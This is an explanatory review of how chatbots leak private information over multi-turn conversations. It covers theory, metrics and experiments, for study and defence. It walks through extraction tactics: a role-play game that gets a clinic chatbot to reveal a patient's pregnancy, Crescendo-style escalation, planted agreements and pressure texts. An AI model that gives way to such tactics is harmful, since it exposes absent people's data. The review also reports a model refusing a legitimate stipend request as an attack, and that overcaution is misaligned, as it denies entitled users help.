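# Privacy leakage by chatbots in multi-turn conversations

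## What counts as a leak and where a chatbot's information sits

Many chatbots have access to private information about people. Privacy leakage occurs when a chatbot gives such information to someone who should not receive it. A chatbot may do this at the first request, or it may refuse the first request and grant a later one, so researchers test whole conversations as well as single replies.

Suppose a clinic's website has a chatbot that books appointments and can look up patients' records. The manager of a patient called Maria opens the chat and asks why she has been coming in. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss patients. He writes that he is driving her there on Thursday and asks about opening hours. In his next message, he asks which entrance is closest to the car park. The chatbot answers both questions. He then proposes a game in which the chatbot plays a receptionist practising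 reminder calls, and it agrees. In his fifth message, he asks the receptionist what Maria should know before she comes. The chatbot answers that she should drink plenty of water before her twelve-week scan at ten, which tells her manager that she is pregnant.

A *turn* is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot refused in the first turn and gave way in the fifth. The game is *role-play*, in which the user asks the chatbot to answer as a character or within a fiction. This chatbot is also an *agent* because it can search records and make bookings as well as talk. It gave away *personal data*, which the European Commission's *Data protection explained* defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual, including separate pieces that identify someone only when put together. EU member states want to keep that definition in the current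 reform of the law, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A *leak* is a disclosure by the chatbot to someone who should not receive that information in that setting.

### Who is involved

The manager is the person asking. Maria is the *data subject*, the legal term for the person the information is about. The clinic is the operator because it put the chatbot on its website, wrote its instructions and connected it to the records. The developer is the company that trained the language model, the program that generates the replies, and it may know nothing about the clinic or its patients. European law sets each organisation's duties according to its role.

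The asker and the data subject can be the same person, as when Maria checks her own appointment. In the harmful case, the data subject is usually absent from the conversation. Maria cannot object to the fifth reply, and she may never learn of it unless someone at the clinic reads the logs.

If Maria had typed the fifth message herself, the same words would have been a helpful reminder rather than a leak. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) uses a buyer's home address on an online marketplace to show that a leak depends on who receives the information and in what situation. A fellow shopper comparing laptops with the buyer has no claim to the address, even if that shopper works for a courier firm, because nobody in that discussion is arranging a delivery. Once the buyer has paid for a laptop, the shop's delivery team needs the address, but its marketing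 team still has no reason to ask for it.

Ebead and colleagues then had pairs of language models act out such situations, with one holding a private detail and the other seeking it. In their baseline runs, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing both parts, the holder gave the detail to every rightful asker. It never told askers like the fellow shopper, who had no relevant role and asked when nothing under discussion required the detail. Other askers without a claim sometimes got it, more often when a real process required the detail but the wrong person asked than when the asker merely held a relevant job elsewhere. The scenarios differed in their activities as well as their roles, so the difference can't be attributed to the asker's role alone. Still, the manager's story about the lift resembles the case where a real process requires the detail but the wrong person asks, since Maria does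 have an appointment and somebody may well need to get her there.

### Contextual integrity

Most research on chatbot privacy explains such cases with the theory of *contextual integrity*. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied the protection of privacy to the norms of particular settings. A doctor's surgery, a school and a friendship each have norms about who may pass on what to whom, and passing on information against those norms violates privacy. Sharing information is not a violation in itself, and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, insists that plenty of sharing is appropriate and does not reduce privacy.

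To judge a flow one has to specify five parameters. Here they are for the chatbot's fifth reply, with three different people at the keyboard:

| Parameter | Maria | Her sister, whom Maria has authorised | Her manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic, through its chatbot | The same | The same |
| Recipient | The patient | A relative | An employer |
| Subject | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Type of information | Time and kind of scan | The same | The same |
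| Terms of transmission | A patient may know her own appointments | With the patient's consent | In confidence, and she has not consented |

The terms of transmission, which Nissenbaum calls transmission principles, are the least familiar of the five parameters. Consent is only one of them. Information may also flow in confidence, because a law requires it, in return for similar information, or for money. Data subjects are not always entitled to all the information about themselves. Nissenbaum cites a US health-privacy rule under which a patient can get psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist approves. A check based on one parameter alone, such as a filter that blocks any mention of a scan, would stop both the leak to the manager and Maria's reminder.

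Nissenbaum defends the norms of health care by appealing to health care's purpose. Patients who fear that their details will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, and then other people's health suffers too. The same reasoning can also work against the patient, for instance when public health officials need to trace an infection. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter to her list, how the recipient uses the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

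For chatbots, the difficult parameter is the recipient. A chatbot on a public website often has only the user's word for who they are. In a group chat, the recipient is everyone present. *MuPPET (2026)*, a set of privacy tests for group conversations, is based on the observation that a model can pass one-to-one tests and still leak information in a group.

### Three sources of private information

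A chatbot can reveal *memorised data*, which is text from its training that the model can reproduce without being shown it again. If a stranger's email address appeared in that text, the clinic's chatbot might produce it, even though the clinic never supplied the address and has no file to delete it from.

Maria's scan came instead from the *context*, which is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply, including instructions, earlier turns and any fetched documents. Fetching documents from a database and adding them to the context is called *retrieval*. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) built test assistants and gave each one, before the first message, a description of its task, a block of records about one person (age, diagnosis codes, prescriptions, calendar entries) and a line for every item marking it as appropriate or inappropriate to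 reveal. The items marked inappropriate were in the same input as the instruction to withhold them, and only the model's behaviour kept them from the user.

The two sources can interact. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) examined memorised data in ten-turn conversations with chatbots that use retrieval. One of its questioning strategies was to steer what the system retrieves before asking for contact details. It found that the accumulated conversation can substantially weaken the privacy benefit associated with retrieval.

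The remaining source of information is the user. People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and a chatbot can draw out more by asking questions or by making the next step depend on an answer. *CAMP (2026)*, which presents a tool for masking such details, warns that a first name in one message, an employer in another and an illness in a third add up to a profile, all of which the operator's software forwards to an outside model. Here the recipient that may not be entitled to the information could be the operator or the developer.

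### How the input for one turn is assembled

When the manager sends his fifth message, the clinic's software combines the operator's instructions, the record it retrieved when he named Maria, the first four turns in full (including the refusal and the agreed game), and the new message. The model generates a reply from all of this, one word or word fragment at a time. The software displays the reply and adds it to the history. It would repeat the whole process for a sixth message.

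The model behind a chatbot usually keeps nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, each request must by default include the full conversation. Programmers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves. In a newer option, still in testing, Anthropic's servers hold the history and the programmer sends only what is new, but the earlier turns still shape the reply. On recent models, an operator can also insert a new instruction partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the opening ones.

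A record fetched in the first turn can therefore still be in the chatbot's context in the fifth, even if the chatbot firmly refused to discuss it. The refusal is in the context too, but only as text. It does not block access to the record, so the chatbot could still reveal it in any later turn.

When a conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, software shortens it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a feature that replaces older turns with a summary written by Claude, and OpenAI offers a similar one that is meant to preserve whatever later turns need. The assistants of Das and colleagues kept the five latest exchanges word for word and summarised the rest, with an instruction to leave out protected details. Without such an instruction, a summary can keep a private fact in the conversation long after the original message has gone. A summary can also restate a user's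 claim as fact. "The user says he is driving Maria" might become "the user is driving Maria", and later replies would rely on that version.

With *memory*, a product stores facts about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) modelled this with ten fictional people, each with about 147 stored facts on topics such as health, housing and money. Their assistants dealt with psychiatrists, landlords and employers. A fact that is appropriate to share with the psychiatrist is still in the assistant's memory when it writes to the landlord.

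### What refusal training does

A language model is first trained to predict text, which gives it no particular reluctance to discuss anyone. Developers then train it on example conversations in which requests for private details are refused. Usually they also have people or another model grade alternative replies, and adjust the model to make replies like the better-graded ones more probable. The model then tends to refuse when the text in its context resembles the training cases. A database permission withholds Maria's record from an unauthorised account whatever its owner types, but refusal training leaves the record in the context and gives the model no way to check who is asking. The model can also refuse legitimate requests. In simulations by Ebead and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to take part even when a university worker needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend, and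 called the set-up a social engineering attack.

### How researchers count leaks

If testers hold a hundred five-turn conversations with the clinic's chatbot and twenty of them contain one leak each, the leak rate is 20 per cent by conversation but 4 per cent by turn (20 in 500). Studies with a hostile questioner mostly report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts in which the questioner got the target information. An attempt is usually a whole conversation. *Say Something Else (2026)* measures how much conversation changes leakage by subtracting the leakage found in the single message from the leakage found after a simulated recipient with no hostile intent asks a natural follow-up question.

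Sharma and colleagues instead measure the share of facts the assistant should have withheld that it disclosed. One of their models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a leakage rate of about 4.7 per cent over six turns. This figure can't be compared directly with an attack success rate of 20 per cent, because the two have different denominators. If a hundred stored facts were off limits for a task, a 4.7 per cent leakage rate would mean that the assistant disclosed nearly five of them in one conversation.

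A chatbot can also get a low leak rate by refusing every request. Ebead and colleagues therefore test whether a model withholds a detail from people who have no right to it and shares it with people who do, so a model that always refuses fails every legitimate request.

A person or a program then has to decide whether a given reply is a leak. A program can search the text for the digits of an account number, but it will miss a number spelled out in words. Ebead and colleagues therefore add a language model as a judge and have a person settle any disagreement between the search and the model. In the clinic example, the search would miss the leak because the chatbot never wrote "pregnant".

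Das and colleagues call a leak *explicit* if the reply states the private fact and *implicit* if the conversation gives enough clues to infer it. In their example of an implicit leak, an assistant mentions a prescription for sertraline and repeated psychotherapy sessions, from which a reader can infer that the patient has depression. Implicit leaks are older than chatbots. Nissenbaum retells a story in which a priest at a party remarks that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest later mentions that he was the first to confess to that priest, and only the two remarks together identify him as the murderer.

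To detect implicit leaks, Das and colleagues have a model guess the secret several times from slightly altered copies of the conversation. They record a leak if the same guess comes up often enough and is correct. They also measure the questioner's progress by taking the probability he gives to an answer after turn *t* and subtracting the probability he gave it before the conversation. The difference must reach a set threshold. A manager who thought pregnancy 30 per cent likely before the chat and 98 per cent likely after it has gained 68 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier probability avoids blaming the chatbot for a guess that anyone could have made beforehand. But the difference can also be large when the questioner becomes confident in a wrong answer, so the guess must also be checked against the true answer.

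Most of these verdicts come from language models, which is a weakness in the evidence. Das and colleagues report that their judge raised no false alarms and missed almost nothing on their tasks. *Say Something Else* reports high agreement between different model judges, but judges that agree can still be wrong. It is harder to judge whether a disclosure was inappropriate than whether it occurred. Sharma and colleagues use one model to find the revealed facts and mark each as fully or partly revealed, and another, GPT-5, to judge whether sharing them broke the norms of the setting. Reasonable people would disagree with some of those verdicts.

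### Exposures that need no conversation

News reports also use the word "leak" for chat logs that become public through faulty storage or sharing. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that the research outlet Cybernews had found an open storage folder belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody had confirmed any malicious access. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed over 370,000 Grok conversations because the chatbot's "share" button published them on open web pages. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* covers a similar, smaller case.

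Nobody had to persuade a model to do anything in these cases, and a model that judged every request perfectly would not have prevented them. The remedies are closed storage and share links that search engines cannot index. The harm can still be as great as in the clinic, because the exposed files contain what users typed when they believed the chat was private.

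## Why a refusal may not last: theoretical explanations

The clinic's chatbot refused Maria's manager in the first turn but told him about her scan in the fifth. Five explanations could account for the change, and several can apply to the same conversation. Each predicts a different pattern of leaks across turns, so researchers can test them separately.

Most of those tests use *jailbreaks*, which are messages or conversations designed to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to commit a crime. Such a request is harmful whoever makes it, but a question about Maria's appointment is a problem if her manager asks it and not if Maria does. Findings about jailbreaks may therefore not hold for private facts.

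### Repeated chances

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. Suppose the chance of a leak is p in every turn, whatever happened in the turns before. The chance of no leak is then 1 − p in one turn and (1 − p)^n in n turns, so the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each turn independently has a 3 per cent chance of a leak, a tester who asks once will see no leak 97 times out of 100. The chance of at least one leak rises to about 46 per cent over 20 turns and about 70 per cent over 40. First leaks would be spread fairly evenly across the turns, falling gradually from 3 per cent of conversations in turn 1 to 1.7 per cent in turn 20.

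The formula also works backwards. A tester who knows what share of conversations leaked within n turns can work out the constant chance per turn that would produce it:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If half of all conversations leak within ten turns and the risk is the same at every turn, the risk per turn, p, is 6.7 per cent. Das and colleagues repeat this calculation at each turn of their simulated audits to see whether the risk rises or falls. However, the result is an average over all the turns so far. If half of the conversations leaked by turn 2 and no more leaked afterwards, the formula would give 29 per cent at turn 2 and 6.7 per cent at turn 10, even though the real risk was zero from turn 3 onwards.

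A model may refuse a harmful request only by chance, because training can make forbidden answers rare without removing them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old model, and collected 100 replies to each, using the same wording every time. An automatic judge that checked for specific and convincing answers counted no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 it counted successes on half of the requests, although some of the replies were incoherent or off the point.

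But those hundred replies were separate attempts, whereas later turns in a conversation depend on earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not apply to a questioner who adapts, or to requests that differ in difficulty.

The formula can be badly wrong simply because some secrets are harder to extract than others. If one secret in ten has a 30 per cent chance of leaking in each turn and the other nine never leak, the average is 3 per cent per turn, as before. But after 20 turns only about 10 per cent of the secrets have leaked, not the 46 per cent the formula predicts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a flexible curve called a Beta distribution. They show that the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts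 then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small when many requests are close to immune. This decline is much slower than (1 − p)^N. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within about two percentage points on average, compared with twelve for a simpler method.

Even that curve may be too smooth. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that many requests never succeeded in 100 tries and others succeeded nearly every time, so it had to add a separate group for requests with no chance of success.

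Whether a model refuses also depends on the earlier turns. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked three models series of similar questions from two collections meant to test refusal. After refusing one question, the models refused the next about 90 per cent of the time. After answering one, they answered the next 67 to 70 per cent of the time. If the previous reply made no difference, these two percentages would add up to 100. They added up to 157 for one collection and 159 for the other.

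Part of this effect is only apparent, because a model that refuses one question is likely to refuse a near-copy for the same reason. When Simhi and colleagues varied only what came before a fixed question, the sums for one of the models fell to 117 and 105. The effect also faded when the questions switched between unrelated topics. So a refusal probably does make another refusal a little more likely, and asking again in the same conversation should work less well than asking in a new one. *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), reports a consistent result. Repeating a refused request barely beat asking once, while a conversation designed to escalate did far better.

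Long conversations are hard to compare with short ones because they give an attacker more tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method may succeed more often because its questions are better, because it chooses well when to retry, or simply because it gets more tries.

### Clues that combine

A questioner can also infer a secret that the chatbot never states. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have depression, so an employer who knows nothing else about a patient should put the probability of depression at 10 per cent. The chatbot refuses to discuss diagnoses but mentions that the patient collects a certain prescription. Half of the patients with depression collect it, as do 2 per cent of the others. That makes 50 patients with depression and 18 without, so the probability rises to 50 in 68, or about 74 per cent.

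Two turns later the chatbot mentions repeated therapy sessions, which 60 per cent of people with depression attend, compared with 5 per cent of other people. That leaves 30 of the 50 people with depression and 0.9 of the 18 without it. The probability that the person has depression rises to about 97 per cent, though no reply has named the diagnosis.

This is Bayes' rule, which is quicker to apply using odds. The starting odds of depression are 1 to 9. The prescription is 25 times as common among people with depression as among people without it, and the therapy is 12 times as common, so the final odds are 1 × 25 × 12 to 9, or 300 to 9.

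Multiplying like this assumes that the clues are independent within each group, which they may not be. Clues that tend to occur together provide less evidence than multiplying suggests. For example, some people without depression take the same drug for anxiety, and they are more likely than most to see a therapist. If 40 per cent of the 18 saw a therapist, rather than 5 per cent, the final probability would be about 81 per cent.

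On this explanation, the risk grows with the number of different facts the questioner collects, and repeating a question doesn't increase it. The chatbot may refuse to name the diagnosis throughout the conversation and still reveal it. A filter that reads one reply at a time could pass every reply, since the leak exists only in the conversation as a whole. A refusal can also be a clue. If the chatbot truthfully answers "no" for patients who don't have depression but declines to comment on those who do, the questioner can infer the diagnosis from the refusal.

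The arithmetic is certain given the numbers, but only experiments can show whether chatbots really reveal such clues. Tests on private records provide direct evidence that they can. In one conversation run by Das and colleagues, the questioning program correctly inferred a patient's depression from a mention of the antidepressant sertraline. But the same program guessed wrong about every patient who had no mental health condition, often because it took general talk about depression or anxiety as a hint. A confident false guess by an employer could be as damaging to the patient as a true one.

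### Continuing in line with earlier replies

A language model generates text that fits the text before it, and in a conversation the model wrote much of that earlier text itself. By the fifth turn, the clinic chatbot's context held two helpful answers and an agreement to play a game, so another answer fit the pattern better than a refusal did.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They described a jailbreak called Crescendo, which opens with a harmless question and then escalates in small steps, each referring back to what the model has just written. They attributed its success to models' tendency to follow patterns and to attend to recent text, especially text the models generated themselves.

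They tested this on a mild case, trying to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually began a refusal. Compliance with the last request was 99.9 per cent after two preparatory questions, but 17.3 per cent without the first of them. It fell below 1 per cent when the last request named the word instead of referring back to the model's own text. They read this last result as evidence that the model's own output causes it to comply. But naming a forbidden word also makes a request look more like the cases on which developers train refusals, which could also explain the drop.

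Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful Crescendo conversations with a small Llama 3 model and with a version hardened against jailbreaks. They trained a classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Then they fed the model the same final reply, preceded by different numbers of earlier turns. The more turns they included, the less of the reply the classifier marked as harmful.

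That supports the view that the conversation changes how the model processes a request, but it gives less support to the claim about the model's own words. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole history into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's, the result was nearly identical. When they hid the earlier replies from the model, the final reply looked more harmful in some conversations and hardly changed in others, where the user's messages probably had most of the effect. Five conversations is a small sample, and the classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness.

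Newer models do not always continue a harmful pattern. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a hundred scenarios in which three harmful actions had already been taken and asked each model to choose the next one. Under neutral instructions, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful action. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they did so in 91 to 98 per cent of scenarios. The same sentence had little effect when the earlier actions were harmless. Some other models chose harmful actions even under neutral instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76 per cent of scenarios, though this fell to 47 per cent when the options appeared in other orders.

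In these scenarios, the history was a list of past actions, not the model's own replies, and the scenarios involved no secrets in the report's sense. Still, an agreed game resembles the added sentence, because the chatbot is asked to stay in character. Whether a game gets a chatbot to reveal private facts for that reason is conjecture.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting the models' earlier replies raised accuracy for all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, and wrong earlier replies made later answers more likely to be wrong. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations a model often did about as well without its own earlier replies. On memorised personal data, *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* compares conversations with and without their history, but clearing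 the history removes both the user's messages and the model's replies, so the comparison can't show which matters.

If this explanation is right, leaks should be rare at first and become more likely with each concession, and deleting the concessions from the conversation should bring the refusals back. The pattern should also help protect privacy, because a refusal makes further refusals more likely. A questioner who starts with the forbidden question therefore makes his task harder, and he has to get the chatbot to agree to something harmless before the pattern helps him.

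### Helpfulness against confidentiality

Developers train a chatbot both to follow instructions and to withhold some information, and a questioner can exploit the conflict between these aims. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this *competing objectives* and includes leaking personal data among the behaviours that developers train models to avoid.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The model had learned to follow harmless instructions about its opening words, and in ordinary text a refusal seldom comes after an enthusiastic agreement. GPT-4 then answered requests that it would otherwise have refused. When the researchers replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, those answers stopped. The effect therefore came from the conflict between the opening and a refusal, not just from the extra instruction.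 They argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train the models to do.

Role-play fits this account well. Asking a chatbot to play a receptionist is harmless, but a receptionist who reminds patients of their appointments has to say what the appointments are. Urgency can work similarly by making a refusal look unhelpful or even dangerous. Wei and colleagues did not test either tactic on a private record like Maria's, so applying their account to the clinic is an inference.

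They also proposed a second way for training to fail, *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns to read and write in far more forms than its refusal training covers, so it may understand an unusual request without recognising that it should refuse. Their example was a request written in a computer encoding. A game of receptionists could also succeed because few of the training examples looked like it.

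Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are hard to separate as explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says it is still not well understood why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model could resist one at a time succeeded in combination, and presents this as evidence for mismatched generalisation. But a combination can also put more pressure on the model to be helpful, so the result doesn't rule out competing objectives.

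The competing-objectives explanation predicts that leaks will jump in the turn where the user applies pressure, whether that is the first turn or the tenth. Even a familiar plea should work if it is urgent enough. The mismatched-generalisation explanation predicts that a calm request should also work if its form is unfamiliar, and that adding that form to the training examples should stop it from working. The evidence for competing objectives is direct for harmful requests and more limited for private facts, although *PrivDrift* (2026) varies the intensity of persuasion in tests on secrets that users disclosed earlier.

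### Claims the model cannot check

Suppose Maria's authorised sister and her manager type exactly the same messages, both claiming to be the sister. If the chatbot has no other information about them, the model receives the same input both times, so each possible reply is as likely for the manager as for the sister. A chatbot that helps the sister 90 per cent of the time will therefore leak to the manager 90 per cent of the time. Better training cannot teach the model to tell them apart, because the inputs are identical. A login or a code sent to a phone number already on file could distinguish them.

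Reasons are also easy to fake. The manager can type that he is driving Maria to the clinic whether or not it is true. An impostor may contradict himself or get a detail wrong, and a model can detect that. But he also learns from the refusal which claim failed, and he can try another.

Leaks of this kind should follow a claim about who the questioner is or why they need the information, and a convincing enough claim should work in the first turn. Further turns help mainly by giving the questioner more chances to find a claim that works. Once the chatbot has accepted a claim, that claim stays in the context and can support later requests.

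A model cannot establish a user's identity from unsupported text. This follows from how the system works and needs no experiment, but how many leaks it causes is still conjecture. Das and colleagues list appeals to authority among their questioners' strategies, but a chatbot might have leaked the same information to the same questioner without such an appeal.

A false identity or pressure from a questioner cannot explain every leak. *MAGPIE* (2025) put assistants with private information into simulated group discussions and told them about the penalties for revealing it. Even when nobody asked for the information, four models revealed it word for word in 16 to 29 per cent of cases.

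### What the timing of leaks suggests

In several simulations, most leaks came early. Sharma and colleagues found that the leakage rate peaked in the first one or two turns and then fell for almost every model. Six turns together leaked up to three times as much distinct information as the first turn alone. If each fact had a constant, independent 3 per cent chance of leaking in each turn, the ratio would be about 5.6.

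*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed conversations of up to 20 turns between a user and a system of several agents. About 62 per cent of the new disclosures after the first turn came by the third turn, and the study found no evidence that disclosures kept accumulating. However, it counted only protected facts that the system disclosed, not what a reader could infer by combining harmless facts, so it provides little evidence about that kind of leak.

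Leaks would become less frequent in later turns if a model reveals some secrets more readily than others, because the easy ones come out first and the rest are harder to extract. If each concession made further leaks more likely, leaks would instead become more frequent. However, the turns in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* followed scripted types, and a questioner who plans to escalate may save the important question until late, so the order of questions may also affect when leaks occur.

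The timing of a leak also depends on the model. In a second paper named *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 often revealed much of their private information by the second or third round, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick tended to do so later. An experimenter therefore can't identify the cause of a leak from its timing alone, and has to keep the secret and the model fixed while changing one thing at a time, such as the pressure, the role-play or the number of attempts.

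## Experiments that vary pressure, role-play and persistence

A user can try to get a secret out of a chatbot by pressuring it, for instance by claiming an emergency. He can also set up a role-play, as Maria's manager did, or persist by asking again or keeping the conversation going. To learn what each tactic adds, an experimenter has to ask for the same secret in different ways and compare the results. Automated attackers that choose their own tactics are less useful for this because they mix tactics as they go.

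### Role-play and a planted agreement

In the best-known comparison, *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues gave ChatGPT people's names and asked for their email addresses. Some names came from university web pages and many from the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from some 150 employees of an American energy company. The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT's training data, but they thought it probably included these emails.

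The researchers asked ChatGPT for personal information in three ways. The first was a plain request. In the second, they asked ChatGPT to play a version of itself without its usual restrictions, let it reply, and then made the request. In the third, they wrote ChatGPT's reply themselves, showing it accepting the role, and added a line inviting it to guess if it could not answer.

| | Plain request | Role-play | Role-play, planted agreement and invitation to guess |
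|---|---|---|---|
| Enron staff (88): gave an address | 0 | 46 | 85 |
| Enron staff: correct address | 0 | 26 (30%) | 37 (42%) |
| Enron staff: correct at least once in five tries | 8% | 61% | 80% |
| Professors (50): gave an address | 1 | 10 | 48 |
| Professors: correct address | 0 | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) |

Role-play clearly made ChatGPT more likely to answer. The third method is harder to interpret because it added a planted agreement and an invitation to guess at the same time, and much of its gain seems to come from guessing. With ordinary role-play, 57 per cent of the addresses ChatGPT gave for Enron staff were right. With the third method, it gave nearly twice as many addresses, but only 44 per cent were right. For the professors, it gave 10 addresses with ordinary role-play and 48 with the third method, and two were right each time.

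Li and colleagues point out that most Enron staff addresses followed an easily guessed pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, so a correct address doesn't prove that ChatGPT had memorised it. None of the methods recovered any of 100 rarer addresses from outside the company, or any complete phone number from 350 pairs of names and numbers. Microsoft's New Bing, which combined ChatGPT with web search, gave 47 of the 50 professors' addresses in answer to a plain request.

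Tests of later models repeat only parts of this comparison. A survey, *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave about 5 and 4 per cent of Enron email addresses correctly, and up to 48 per cent when the request included other addresses from the same collection. Those examples also reveal the pattern of the addresses, so here too the models may have guessed rather than recalled them. These results do not show whether role-play would still have such an effect on the leading models of 2026.

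### Urgency and a change of subject

If the secret is in the conversation, the experimenter knows the model has it and can check the answer exactly. Each of the 1,000 dialogues in *PrivDrift* opens with an invented person giving the chatbot a phone number, an email address, a US social security number or a credit card number as part of an ordinary task. The request for that detail follows immediately in about a fifth of the dialogues, and after two to six turns of unrelated questions and writing tasks in the rest.

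The request has a neutral version, one that gives a reason, such as needing the number for a form, and an urgent one. Each goes to a separate copy of the same conversation, so the model's context never includes the other two. A dialogue counts as leaking if any of the three requests obtains the detail. The other figures below are shares of individual requests.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
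|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues that leaked | 38.7% | 47.7% | 54.6% |
| Neutral request | 28.1% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Justified request | 22.0% | 40.5% | 33.3% |
| Urgent request | 29.2% | 32.9% | 40.6% |
| Email address | 57.1% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Phone number | 46.1% | 70.9% | 57.2% |
| Social security number | 1.1% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Credit card number | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

Urgent requests lowered the leak rate of GPT-OSS-120B by more than six percentage points compared with neutral ones. *PrivDrift* suggests that signs of pressure may have triggered the model's safety training. The other two models leaked most often when the request was urgent, but their rates were less than two points higher than for a neutral request. Both of those models leaked less when the request included a reason.

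The kind of secret mattered far more than the wording of the request. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association with leakage was between 0.59 and 0.77 for the kind of secret in the three models, and below 0.08 for the wording. This also explains why the three requests tended to succeed or fail together. If they had succeeded independently, GPT-OSS-120B would have leaked in about 76 per cent of dialogues instead of 47.7 per cent. About half of the dialogues seem to have contained an email address or phone number, so the model must have repeated nearly all of those under at least one wording and almost always withheld the other two kinds of secret.

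Changing the subject did not reliably protect the secret. Leak rates dipped after about three unrelated turns and then rose again. In every model, the rate stayed well above a tenth of its starting level, the threshold *PrivDrift* set for counting a secret as lastingly suppressed. However, even the dialogues with six unrelated turns averaged only 568 words, so the result provides little evidence about conversations that last for hours.

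The test's main weakness is that nothing in the dialogues shows that the person asking for the phone number isn't its owner. If Maria gives the clinic's chatbot her number and asks for it four turns later, the chatbot leaks nothing by repeating it.

*PrivDrift* argues that people share devices and sessions, and that instructions might enter the conversation through a web page or document. Those risks are real, but its dialogues include neither a second user nor an outside document. The model would receive the same text from the owner as from a stranger, so it could only score zero for leakage by refusing the owner too. GPT-OSS-120B's perfect record on card numbers may therefore mean that it won't tell customers their own card numbers.

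The figures of 38.7 to 54.6 per cent therefore measure how readily a model repeats a detail, and quoting them as the share of conversations in which a stranger learns something private would be misleading. This objection applies less to the comparisons between wordings and between kinds of secret. Those comparisons suggest that the models react to how sensitive a detail looks, and an email address looks harmless even when its owner has good reason to hide it.

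### Secrets for authorised users only

A test can distinguish leaks from permitted disclosures by telling the model who may have a secret, then testing it with both authorized and unauthorized users. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called PasswordEval. In each of its 500 scenarios, the operator's instructions contain a secret, a password, and an order to reveal the secret only to a user who supplies the password. One user supplies it and another does not. The secrets, such as the hidden ingredient in a dish or the name of a project, aren't personal data, but revealing one to the user without the password is clearly a leak.

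The researchers then added pressure with a fixed text that told the model to fulfil every request, said that no password was necessary, and presented the conversation as hypothetical, educational and fictional. The table shows how often some of the models withheld both the secret and the password from the unauthorised user, and how often they correctly served the authorised user.

| Model | Withheld: plain request | Withheld: under pressure | Served: plain request | Served: under pressure |
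|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 50.6% | 58.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.4% | 15.0% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 97.8% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 83.4% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 100% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

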